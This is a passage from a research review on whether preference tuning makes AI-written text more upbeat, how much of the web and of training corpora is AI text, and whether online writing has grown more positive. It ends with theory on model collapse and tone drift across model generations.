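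The evidence that preference tuning *can* change emotional tone is stronger. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, studied expressions of distress in models that users repeatedly tell to try again. Tuned Gemma models sometimes expressed self-reproach and despair, while the replies of tuned Qwen and OLMo models stayed calm. To find the source of the difference, the researchers had base and tuned models continue the same partial replies. The three base models behaved fairly similarly. When the partial reply was neutral, 6 percent of the tuned Gemma's continuations expressed high frustration, compared with 2 percent for its base model and none for the tuned Qwen and OLMo. Post-training therefore increased expressions of distress in one family and reduced them in the other two.

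Soligo and colleagues then tuned Gemma on 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, with a calm reply as the preferred one. Highly frustrated replies fell from 35 percent to 0.3 percent, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of questions. This is experimental evidence that preference tuning on a few hundred comparisons can have a large effect on negative emotion. However, the researchers chose the pairs to produce that effect, and replies to a user who keeps rejecting the model's answers are very different from blog posts.

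Some optimism may be present before tuning. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how winning or losing money would feel, from −50 to +50. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gave about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it, whereas people in a similar experiment rated gains and losses about equally strongly. Marks and Vollberg call the result preliminary, and it comes from a single base model. *SoundnessBench* (2026) found that the base and tuned versions of a Qwen3.5 model each recognised only about 19 percent of the research proposals that experts considered weak. By contrast, *OptimismBench* (2026) attributes the direction of bias in two model families' probability estimates to post-training.

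Base models trained without text from tuned models are also getting harder to find. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compares OpenAI's older davinci-002 to steel made before nuclear testing, because newer base models such as Llama may have learned from other models' output. A base model that had picked up a chatbot's tone from the web would sound upbeat before its own tuning. Comparing it with its tuned version would then underestimate the effect of tuning and could make the upbeat tone seem to come from human writing.

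### Summaries that became more neutral

Krasitskii and colleagues report what looks like the opposite effect. They trained Llama and Mistral models with DPO and PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles in eight languages. They conclude that both methods push summaries towards neutral sentiment.

Their main metric doesn't show this, because it measures only the variance of sentiment scores within a text. If a review has one delighted sentence scoring +0.8 and one furious sentence scoring −0.8, and its summary has two sentences that both score +0.6, the variance falls to zero. That would count as a shift to neutral, although average sentiment has risen from 0 to 0.6. Their other metric compares the full distributions of scores in the source and the summary, so it detects that they differ but not which is more positive.

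The study found a narrower emotional range after preference tuning. Variance was 0.210 after supervised fine-tuning alone, 0.138 after DPO and 0.121 after PPO. This fits the loss of conflict and surprise in the OLMo stories, but average valence could still have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

Krasitskii and colleagues blame the penalty for departing from the original model, arguing that it suppresses the rarer words that carry feeling. In their results, variance falls from 0.58 to 0.44 as β rises from 0.05 to 0.2. Variance should have risen, because a larger β should keep the tuned model closer to the original, which had more emotional variety. Either training ended far from the formula's optimum, or something else in the set-up changed along with β.

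Their remedy is a sentiment-aware penalty, which is weaker for words that carry feeling. They report that reducing the penalty for those words by 30 percent cut the drift by 18.2 percent, and halving it cut the drift by 21.7 percent. It is unclear how they calculated these figures, since the divergence between source and summary fell by 23 and 28 percent, respectively. The summaries' overlap with reference summaries hardly changed, so the remedy did little harm to quality.

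However, the remedy of Krasitskii and colleagues could backfire if the goal is to avoid cheerfulness. It protects strong feeling of any kind, so a reward that leans positive could push the model further towards happy words. Where judges favour happy words, halving the penalty on those words has much the same effect as lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 in the example of the endings, which raised the share of happy endings from 73 to 88 percent.

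### Examples, instructions and customers

Supervised fine-tuning is the most plausible alternative explanation for the upbeat tone. If the example answers are friendly and encouraging, the model learns to write that way before preference tuning begins. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how models respond to unbalanced examples, using political and religious opinions instead of tone. They trained base models on mixtures in which 0 to 100 percent of the answers matched the majority view of one group. On the questions that the training covered, supervised fine-tuning alone made models more one-sided than their examples. If the same is true of tone, mostly cheerful examples could produce an even more cheerful model.

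The order of the stages matters too. Liu and colleagues found that a second round of supervised training on balanced examples could remove an existing preference, while balanced DPO left it largely in place. A developer could therefore collect balanced comparisons and still release an upbeat model because it had learned the tone from the supervised examples. Someone who saw only the finished model would probably attribute the tone to the judges' preferences.

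Instructions can change tone without any training. Companies usually give their chatbots a system prompt, which contains instructions that the user doesn't see. Soligo and colleagues added reassuring text to Gemma's prompts, such as a statement that it was naturally calm. In three-turn conversations, this lowered its average frustration score from 4.3 to 2 on a ten-point scale, although 10.5 percent of replies still showed high frustration. A system prompt that asks for warmth could presumably make replies more cheerful too. But system prompts can't explain the differences between base and tuned models in the OLMo stories, because every tuned version received the same instruction.

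Publishers also have reasons to ask for an upbeat tone. A hotel wants its rooms to sound inviting, whether a person or a model writes the description. Such requests can't account for the happier plots and friendlier characters in the story experiments described earlier, because the researchers didn't ask for them. Publishers' requests could still explain much of the tone of AI text online if publishers use models more for adverts and product pages than for complaints or news. In that case, the web could become more upbeat because promotional writing had become cheaper, even if tuning had no effect on tone.

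## How much AI text is on the web, and how much enters training corpora?

Recent estimates of how much web text AI has written or edited range from 10 to 35 percent. Much of this variation arises because the teams counted different pages. There is less evidence about the share of AI text in training corpora, which could be higher or lower than on the web because of the steps used to turn web text into a corpus.

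### The main estimates

The broadest estimate comes from Visokay and colleagues, who put the share of AI text at 24 percent based on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots. The detector flagged 10 percent of the pages from July 2026. It flagged 35 percent of the pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

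*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covered only new pages. It sampled the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages over time, and used the oldest copy of each page. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) counted sites that consist mostly of AI text, judging each site by 15 of its pages.

| Study | What it counts | Date | Share | Corrected for detector errors |
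|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language | August 2026 | 24% | Yes |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 32.8% | Yes |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% | No |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English pages | Mid-2025 | 35% | No |
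| He and colleagues | English sites that are mostly AI text | January to July 2026 | 20.9% | No |

Many web pages predate ChatGPT, so the AI share of new pages is much higher than the AI share of the whole web. If 700 of 1,000 pages were from before ChatGPT and AI wrote 105 of the 300 newer ones, AI text would make up 35 percent of the new pages but only 10.5 percent of the total. The two Pew figures could differ for this reason. However, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date in their code, and they are not a random sample. News sites and blogs probably date their pages more often than shops do.

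The 20.9 percent figure also seems to apply to new sites. He and colleagues dated each site by its earliest page in their sample, and only 7.3 percent of all their sites archived since 2020 were mostly AI text.

### Correcting for detector errors

Detectors wrongly flag some human pages (false positives) and miss some AI pages (false negatives). Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pages contain AI text, and that a detector misses 30 percent of AI pages and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. It flags 140 AI pages and 40 human pages, or 18 percent of the total. Anyone who knows the two error rates can work backwards:

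true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

Here that gives (0.18 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.30 − 0.05), which is 0.20, the correct answer.

Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction, with two detectors and separate false-positive rates for different kinds of page. They estimated those rates from 30 snapshots taken before 2022. The web then contained almost no AI text, so nearly every flag was a mistake. As a check, they ran a more accurate commercial detector on 20,100 of the early pages, and it flagged only two. They used texts of known origin to estimate how much AI text the detectors miss. Their main detector, Open Pangram, caught about 72 percent of fully AI-written English text.

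Correcting for detector errors does not explain why one team found AI text on 32.8 percent of English-only pages when the Pew Research Center found it on 10 percent. Both teams used Open Pangram, on snapshots about a month apart. Pew reports that the detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. With that false-positive rate and a false-negative rate of 28 percent, the correction formula raises Pew's 10 percent to just under 13 percent. The detector would have to miss about 72 percent of AI pages for the corrected figure to reach 32.8 percent.

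Page length probably explains more of the gap. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which made up 58 percent of the archive's pages. The Pew team doesn't report a minimum. If none of the shorter pages contained AI text, 32.8 percent of the longer pages would be about 19 percent of all pages. The remaining difference, 19 percent versus 13 percent, may come from the detector's settings or from how each team extracted the text. For training data, the share among longer pages is more relevant, since developers discard most pages with little text.

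The published range for the overall estimate, 22.9 to 24.4 percent, looks too narrow to cover all the uncertainty. A quarter of the pages are bilingual, and Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5 percent of bilingual pages from before 2022. The researchers estimate that 20.2 percent of bilingual pages were AI-written in August 2026. If the false-positive rate had risen by five percentage points since 2021, the simple formula would lower that estimate to about 10 percent. The researchers' model allows for some change in the error rates, but it can't fully separate a change in the detector from a change in the web.

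Newer language models may have the opposite effect and make estimates from open detectors too low, especially for the most recent pages. The method that He and colleagues used relied on Binoculars, an open detector that Visokay and colleagues also used as their second one. After the website company Wix overhauled its AI site builder in September 2026, the method missed all 67 sites that He's team built with the new version. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector recognised all the Wix sites, so the text was still detectable.

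### Where the AI text is

AI text is more common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, which gives a site a higher score when many well-linked sites link to it. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 27.5 percent of pages in the bottom 90 percent of domains, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. It appeared on 11.6 percent of pages in the top 0.001 percent of domains, which include WordPress.org and the Internet Archive.

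The type of domain matters even more. The share was 29.5 percent on .com, 14.6 percent on .org, 6.1 percent on .edu and 5.8 percent on .gov. Differences in language, length and links explain only a small part of this gap. Bestvater and colleagues found lower levels but the same order, flagging 9.4 percent of .com pages and about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages in 2026.

Commercial motives help explain the pattern. According to He and colleagues, 79.6 percent of mostly-AI sites had a clear financial reason to attract visitors, compared with 59.9 percent of other sites. One advertising account was linked to 18 sites, each on a narrow subject such as eggs, with over 290,000 posts in total.

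This fits the earlier suggestion that cheaper promotional writing could make the web more upbeat. Sites that rely on AI also seem to publish more. Among established sites in Bing's search results, the median site with mostly AI text had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before it, compared with 0.7 times as many for the median other site.

### From web page to training corpus

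Common Crawl is the main source for the best-documented corpora. It supplies 97 percent of the documents available in Dolma 3, the Allen Institute's corpus for Olmo 3, and all of those in two other open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026).

The share of AI text in a corpus may depend more on the choice of snapshots than on any filter. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes an English corpus built from snapshots taken between 2013 and 2024. FineWeb now runs to June 2025, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026). Growth rates reported by Visokay and colleagues imply that about 16 percent of English-only pages contained AI text in January 2025. If each year from 2013 to 2024 supplied the same number of pages, only 1 or 2 percent of them would contain AI text. If a developer used only snapshots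 from the summer of 2026, about a third of the pages would contain AI text before filtering.

Software then extracts the main text from each page and discards menus, footers and adverts. Next, filters select pages by language. Selecting English raises the share of AI text, because only 17.0 percent of pages without any English contain it. Requiring a minimum page length probably raises the share too. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 30.2 percent of pages with at least 300 words and 15.2 percent of those with fewer than 150. Detectors work less well on short pages, however, which may exaggerate the difference.

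*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes three simple rules for removing web pages that don't look like prose. They reject pages where few lines end in punctuation, many lines repeat, or most lines are very short. Together they removed about 22 percent of the text in a test. Hugging Face, which built FineWeb, says it treats data as low quality if it makes test models perform worse. The filtering is therefore not meant to remove AI text or preserve the web's tone, and AI articles with tidy paragraphs should pass rules like these easily.

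Even nonsense sometimes passes the filters used to build training corpora. Some website owners use a program called Nepenthes to trap crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated gibberish. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that a reproduction of FineWeb's filters kept 3.0 percent of the archived maze pages, and that one such page is in the released corpus. The language filter gave that page a score of 98.5 percent for being English.

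Deduplication removes repeated pages. In *CuraWeb*, deleting exact copies reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. This step removes the duplicates if a hundred shops copy a manufacturer's product description, but not if they each publish a different AI rewording of it. FineWeb also removes near-copies, but thoroughly reworded text would probably survive. Deduplication could therefore increase the share of AI text, though nobody seems to have measured this.

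Training-data filters remove most web pages. Graf and colleagues applied Dolma 3's filters to pages with reader comments, and only 7.2 percent of those with ordinary comments survived. When filters keep so few pages, a small difference between the rates at which they keep AI and human pages can have a large effect on the AI share. If 24 percent of pages are AI text and the filters keep 7 percent of human pages but 10 percent of AI pages, the AI share rises to 31 percent.

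### Do quality filters favour AI text?

Quality classifiers are the most likely source of such a preference, because developers often train them on model-written text or on models' judgements. To make FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of FineWeb, its developers had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings and kept the pages that scored at least 3. This cut the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

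*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested whether writing style affects the scores such classifiers give. The researchers had a Qwen model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three classifiers gave the rewrites higher average scores. FineWeb-Edu's average rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas examined. Depending on the classifier, 5 to 7 percent of pages moved from below the usual threshold to above it.

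This is good evidence that a model's rewrite can get a page into a corpus when the original would have failed. It doesn't show that the classifiers favour AI authorship, because a human editor's imitation of Wikipedia might have done just as well. It also doesn't show that they favour cheerfulness, since Wikipedia's style is fairly neutral. Comparing neutral and upbeat rewrites of the same pages would test that more directly.

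The DCLM classifier has a more direct link to chatbot style. According to *Gaperon* (2025), its developers trained it with model-written instruction data and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply as positive examples, and ordinary web pages as negative ones. This classifier filtered the web pages used to train OLMo 2. A page that reads like a chatbot's answer might well score highly, and so might a friendly human explanation.

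Models used as judges may also prefer text by other models. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), two Llama models rated human summaries 0.57 and 1.06 points below the average for AI summaries. This is only weak evidence of how models would rate web pages, because the AI summaries may have been better and rating summaries is a different task.

Quality filters could also reduce the share of AI text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours education and history over business, entertainment and travel, so it should remove many of the commercial pages where AI text is common. The effect on tone is even harder to predict. FineWeb-Edu is more like Wikipedia and academic writing than FineWeb is, and less like Reddit and 4chan, so it probably contains fewer holiday adverts but also fewer angry arguments. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) notes that some developers also remove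 content they consider undesirable. Removing abuse would make a corpus more positive even if it contained no AI text.

The share of AI text in a training corpus also depends on how much of each source developers use. If AI text makes up 30 percent of the filtered web pages, and those pages supply 70 percent of a corpus whose other sources contain none, the overall share is 21 percent. Repeating some pages during training can change the share the model sees. A page that AI lightly edited also counts the same as one it wrote entirely, so these percentages are a poor measure of how strongly the text reflects a model's style.

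### Text that developers generate on purpose

Developers also add model-written text themselves. A common method is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites existing web pages in formats such as encyclopedia articles or tutorials. In one experiment in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), a Llama 3.2 model prompted to write tutorials produced more than 10.5 million documents.

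Developers use models to rewrite training data because this can work better than filtering. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) compared using a model to score pieces of code with using it to rewrite them. Rewriting took 22 percent more computing power but improved results on coding tests much more. These results show why a developer might rewrite weak material instead of discarding it, though they don't show that rewriting helps with ordinary prose.

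Rephrasing web pages with a model can bring its style into a corpus regardless of how much AI text is online. A developer could use only web pages from before 2022, have a chatbot rewrite half of them, and end up with a corpus that is half AI text. The chatbot has usually been preference-tuned, so any tone it acquired from that tuning could pass directly to a model trained on the corpus.

The direction of that change probably depends on the prompt. A request for an encyclopedia article should produce drier prose than a request for a friendly tutorial. Developers choose the prompts, so they can correct an unwanted tone more easily than they could across billions of web pages.

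### What developers disclose

Developers of open models provide the clearest information about what enters training corpora. Hugging Face has released FineWeb along with the code that produced it, and the Allen Institute has documented the filters for Dolma 3. Outside researchers can therefore search these corpora, reproduce the filters and run an AI-text detector or a sentiment program on the resulting text.

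The companies behind the leading commercial models don't publish their corpora. Even when a company releases a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, it may keep the data private. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes the training sets for Meta's Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3 as non-public, although both companies have said that they used model-made labels to select educational pages. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) says that Meta did not release details of how it trained Llama 3's quality classifier. Without the data, outsiders can't tell how much AI text such a corpus contains, how much of that text the company generated on purpose or whether filtering changed the tone.

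AI companies may not know precisely how much of the web text in their training corpora is AI-written. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that people who assemble web corpora see only the text, without a label showing whether a model wrote it. Checking is possible but expensive at this scale. He et al. estimate that classifying 100,000 sites costs about $300 with their open detector, which misses text from many of the newest models, and over $100,000 with Pangram's commercial one. Companies could most easily disclose how much AI text they generate for training on purpose, since they can keep exact records of it.

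## Has the web become more upbeat?

New web pages have probably become somewhat more upbeat since ChatGPT's release, but nobody has shown how much of the change comes from the way AI writes. The broadest study found a wide gap in tone between AI and human pages, but didn't check whether the two groups contained the same kinds of page. Studies of a single kind of writing allow fairer comparisons, and both petitions and student reports became more positive once AI tools arrived.

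### The Internet Archive study

Dolezal and colleagues estimated the AI share of newly published pages and also measured those pages' tone. They drew 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025 and aiming for 10,000 web addresses a month. They took the longest paragraph from each page and kept it if it was in English and had at least 100 words. They used Pangram v3 to identify AI text and a sentiment classifier to label each page positive, neutral or negative.

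Months with more AI text tended to have a larger share of positive pages. The correlation was 0.56 (p = 0.0003). If the two were unrelated, a correlation this strong would occur by chance only about three times in 10,000. The average positive sentiment score was 0.7042 for pages that AI had written or helped to write, and 0.3400 for other pages.

Dolezal and colleagues describe this as 107 percent higher. The score is apparently the probability that the classifier gave to the label "positive", averaged over pages. A doubled score therefore means that the classifier rated the AI pages as much more likely to be positive, not that they were twice as cheerful. Many mildly pleasant pages could produce such a score.

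The researchers also asked 303 American adults whether online writing feels "increasingly sanitized and artificially cheerful" as AI content becomes more common. Of these, 72.0 percent agreed, 12.7 percent disagreed and the rest were neutral. This is weak evidence about tone, because someone who finds online writing bland but not cheerful might still agree. Majorities also agreed with the survey's five other complaints about AI text, including four that the researchers' measurements did not support. The answers may therefore reflect a general dislike of AI text more than anything people had noticed about its tone.

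### What the gap would mean for the web

Suppose that the gap is real and that AI pages took the place of pages that would have scored 0.34. The average for any mixture of the two is then:

average score = 0.34 + 0.3642 × AI share

Dolezal and colleagues estimated that 35 percent of new pages in mid-2025 were AI text, which would make the average about 0.47. The estimate for all crawlable pages in August 2026 is 24 percent, which would make it about 0.43. Both would be large increases from 0.34, but a training corpus drawn evenly from the web of 2013 to 2024, with only 1 or 2 percent AI text, would still average less than 0.35.

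The average across all web pages could differ from these figures because Dolezal and colleagues took only one page from each site and skipped pages deep in a site's folders. A site with 20,000 AI articles therefore counts no more than a site with a single page. Front pages and "about us" pages, where people tend to promote themselves, probably make up more of the sample than of the web.

### How far to trust the result

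The sentiment classifier is a questionable choice for web pages because its developers trained it on 124 million tweets. It may score a drain company's claim to be "proud" and "passionate" the same way it scores a happy person's tweet. Dolezal and colleagues compared four AI-text detectors before choosing one, but they describe no similar test of the sentiment classifier.

It also used only the first 500 characters, or about 80 words. This could make the gap look too small, since the stories and news articles discussed earlier were most optimistic towards the end. It could equally make the gap look too large if AI pages open with a sales pitch and then become less upbeat.

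The correlation may not be causal, because the AI share of new pages rose over most of the period and would correlate with anything else that rose between 2022 and 2025. The p-value doesn't rule this out, because it treats the months as independent. The Internet Archive may also have changed which sites it collects. In the study's favour, four of the other five measures that Dolezal and colleagues tested showed no significant correlation with the AI share, so not everything about the web was changing along with it.

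The correlation is also weaker than the gap would suggest. If the AI share rose steadily from 0 to 35 percent and nothing else changed, the share of positive pages should have risen by about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 usable pages a month, chance would typically move each month's figure by only about 1.5 points, so the correlation should have been above 0.9. A correlation of 0.56 would better fit a rise of about 4 points. The true rise could still have been 13 points if the usable samples were much smaller than 1,000 pages, or if something unrelated to AI changed the tone from month to month.

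One possible reason for a smaller rise is that AI mostly writes pages that would have been cheerful anyway. AI text is most common on sites that few others link to, and Visokay and colleagues' examples of these include a dog-walking service in Louisville, a German hair salon and a French roofing contractor.

He and Govindan reported that 79.6 percent of mostly-AI sites and 59.9 percent of others had a clear financial motive. These shares allow a rough check on how much of the gap in tone financial motive could explain. Suppose that a page's tone depends only on whether its site has such a motive, not on who wrote it. The effect is largest if non-commercial pages score zero. Commercial pages must then average 0.57 to give human pages their overall average of 0.34, and AI pages would average 0.796 × 0.57, or 0.45. The resulting gap of 0.11 is less than a third of the 0.36 that Dolezal and colleagues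 found.

So the commercial motive alone looks too small to explain the gap. But the check is crude, because "commercial" covers both a plumber's sales page and a news site that carries adverts. If AI writes many more sales pages and far fewer news reports, the mix of pages could explain much more than a third of the gap.

### How to separate the causes

The possible causes predict different changes over time:

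| Explanation | Tone of human pages | Tone of all new pages | Tone of sites that switched to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes more cheerfully than the people it replaces | No change | More positive | More positive |
| AI replaces people on pages that were already cheerful | Less positive | No change | No change |
| AI makes it cheap to add promotional pages | No change | More positive | No change |
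| All web writing is becoming more cheerful | More positive | More positive | More positive, but no more than other sites |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The correlation is evidence against the second being the only one, because the share of positive pages would not then have risen with the share of AI-written text.

Dolezal and colleagues have published their code and data, so it should be fairly easy to plot the average score of human pages, and of all pages, by month. Matching AI and human pages by month and type of site would also help. So would testing whether the share of positive pages jumped in the same months as the AI share, because two series that merely drift upwards together would usually fail that test.

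Sites that switched to AI would provide the best evidence, because the business and its subject stay the same. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, and on 14.0 percent the later pages looked clearly more like AI text. When they shuffled the dates, only about 1 percent of sites met the same standard. One site that seems to have switched covered employee benefits under the same author's name throughout. Nobody seems to have run a sentiment program on these pages and compared the results with those from sites that didn't switch.

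Later training corpora would contain more cheerful text under either the first or the third explanation. But making models write more neutrally would help much less under the third, because publishers would presumably still ask for promotional pages.

The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* (2026) reports that the team is working with the Internet Archive on a tool to keep tracking the AI share of the web. Data over a longer period would make the trend clearer, but it would not separate the causes unless the tool also recorded each page's type.

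### Petitions before and after an AI writing tool

Petitions avoid much of the problem with marketing, because nearly everyone who writes one is asking for something to change. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) examines Change.org, which in 2023 added a tool that turns a short description of a cause into a full petition. The United States, Britain and Canada got full access in October 2023, eleven weeks before Australia. The researchers collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 and estimated that, during those eleven weeks, AI wrote over half of the petitions from countries with the tool.

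The delay in Australia allowed an unusually good comparison. Changes there probably had nothing to do with the tool, so the researchers subtracted them from the changes in the other three countries. They found that the tool added about 54 words to the median petition, previously 110 words long, and raised its reading level by 1.5 school grades. It also made petitions more similar.

For tone, however, Corpus and colleagues only compared VADER scores for 237,020 petitions from before the tool with scores for 182,229 from 2024, when all four countries had it. The share of positive wording in the average sentence rose and the share of neutral wording fell. They call the increase modest and show it in a graph without stating its size. Without a comparison country, they cannot rule out that petitions would have become more positive without the tool. Applying the Australian comparison to the same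 scores would largely solve this problem, and the full text is available on request to published academic researchers.

Negative wording did not become less common in petitions overall, although the amount varied less from one petition to the next. In stories and news, by contrast, AI text seems to be less negative. A petition needs a grievance, so perhaps the model keeps the complaint and adds hopeful wording about the solution. The titles fit this idea. Their most common verbs before the tool was introduced included "stop" and "let", while "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent afterwards.

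If AI wrote over half of these petitions and the shift was still modest, the difference between AI and human writing of the same kind may be smaller than the Internet Archive figures suggest. This is weak evidence, because the two teams used different sentiment programs and a petition against a factory closure gives its writer less room to be cheerful than a company's home page does.

Petitions did not get more support with the new style. The share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3), so there was no clear effect. The share that reached ten signatures was, if anything, lower. Yet human raters judged petitions posted after the launch to be better written and more persuasive, on average, than earlier ones.

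A style can therefore spread even if it doesn't win over the people it is meant to persuade. Change.org offered AI drafts, and enough writers accepted them to change the typical petition within weeks. By early 2026, the home page no longer gave some visitors the option to start a petition without AI.

### Ten years of student reports

Student reports are even further from marketing. *Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era* (2025) analysed 4,820 research reports that 2,000 psychology students wrote between 2016 and 2025. The reports became more positive after ChatGPT's release, whatever their topic and whether or not their results were statistically significant, so more exciting findings don't explain the change.

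This series has two advantages over the Internet Archive study. It covers more than six years before ChatGPT's release, so the researchers could see how student writing was already changing. They also had GPT models rewrite reports from that period, and the rewritten versions resembled the later reports more closely than the originals did, in both style and sentiment. According to the University of Warwick, which led the study, neither grades nor examiners' feedback showed a corresponding change (*Positive & Polished*, 2025).

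The evidence that AI caused the shift is fairly good but indirect, because no student disclosed using AI and there was no comparison group without access to it. Words associated with ChatGPT, such as "delve", became much more common until 2024 and then declined in 2025, possibly because students were removing obvious signs of AI use. Removing "delve" would not make a report less upbeat, so a positive tone could last longer than the words people use to spot AI text. These reports are also mostly absent from the public web, so they show that AI can change the tone of a whole group's writing but not that it has done so online.

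### News and social media

Studies of news and social media over longer periods show no consistent trend in tone. *Characterizing Linguistic Shifts in Croatian News via Diachronic Word Embeddings* (2025) found that Croatian news had become more positive in recent periods. Negative labels also became slightly more common, especially in headlines, while neutral ones became less common. The researchers suggest several causes other than AI, including lighter subjects, more satire and a reaction to gloom elsewhere. They also warn that the shift may affect models trained on text from different periods, which would be true whatever caused it.

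Comparing the tone of social media posts before and after a given date can be misleading. *Journalists, Emotions, and the Introduction of Generative AI Chatbots* (2024) found that journalists' tweets were more positive and less negative after ChatGPT's launch than before it. The main analysis predicted tone only from whether a tweet came before or after the launch, so it can't show that AI wrote or influenced any of the tweets. When the researchers adjusted for how happy Twitter was overall, the fall in negative emotion was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.098). Part of the apparent change was probably a change in Twitter's general mood.

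In other studies, tone stayed the same or became more negative. *An Exploratory Case Study on Data Breach Journalism* (2024) found that the tone of one site's articles about stolen data remained stable, with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative articles. According to *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), Reddit discussions of OpenAI and Google became more negative, mainly because critical comments replaced neutral ones. This reflects opinions of the two companies more than how people write on Reddit.

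*How crowd accidents are reported in the news media* (2023) has the longest series, which covers deadly crowd accidents. It reports that the fear score of headlines rose from 0.5 for 1900 to 1979 to nearly 0.8 in recent years, while the emotions in the articles changed little. The researchers suggest that newspapers use frightening headlines to attract readers, and cite similar findings for a much broader range of news. Language models can't have contributed much to a trend that was already visible by 2023. If headlines are still becoming more frightening for commercial reasons, cheerful AI text could be counteracting this without making the news more upbeat overall.

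## What theory says about tone in repeated training

Mathematical models can show when an upbeat tone would keep growing from one generation of language models to the next and when it would stop growing, but the results depend heavily on assumptions that the web doesn't always meet.

Much of this theory concerns model collapse, which is a loss of variety rather than a change in average tone. Suppose a corpus has 20 gloomy pages, 60 neutral pages and 20 cheerful pages. A collapsing model trained on it might write 100 neutral pages, with the same average tone but no variety. A model whose tone is shifting might write 10 gloomy pages, 60 neutral pages and 30 cheerful pages, which raises the average tone but keeps all three kinds of page.

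### Model collapse and its critics

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes two stages of collapse. Models first lose the rarest kinds of text. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied. The main cause is chance. If one page in a million covers some obscure subject and the next model learns from a million pages, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them covers it, in which case later models can't recover the subject.

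The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on text generated by the previous one. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. Perplexity started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points when later versions were trained only on model-written text. It rose only slightly when each version's training data also included a random 10 percent of the original articles.

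Critics object that older web text remains available after a model is trained. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on children's stories. The original stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data was AI text. Prediction errors grew when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but not when the new stories were added to the old. For a much simpler kind of model, Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved that the error grows without limit when new data replaces the old. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended that work by proving that the error stays below a fixed bound when the data accumulates.

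Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse. They expect no catastrophic loss of quality under realistic conditions, but they expect models to lose some rare material. But Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, still write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

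None of the eight definitions of collapse covers a shift in average tone, so evidence that models avoid collapse is only weak evidence that their average tone stays stable. In the simplest example that Shumailov and colleagues analysed, each generation estimates an average and a spread from a sample of the previous generation's output. The spread shrinks to zero, but Schaeffer and colleagues observe that the growing error comes from the average, which drifts randomly.

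Random changes in average tone are far too small to explain a positive tone across the web. If the tone of individual pages has a standard deviation of 0.5 and each generation learns from a million pages, the average typically moves by 0.0005 per generation and is as likely to fall as to rise. A lasting change needs something that shifts the tone in the same direction every generation.

### A simple model of average tone

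Preference tuning could provide such a push. The following model is an illustration and does not come from any published study. Let *h* be the average tone of human text and *f* the AI share of each corpus. Suppose that tuning always makes a model's writing more positive than its corpus by the same amount, *d*. Then:

next corpus = (1 − *f*) × *h* + *f* × (current corpus + *d*)

The tone stops changing when the next corpus matches the current one, which happens at:

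corpus tone = *h* + *f* × *d* ÷ (1 − *f*)

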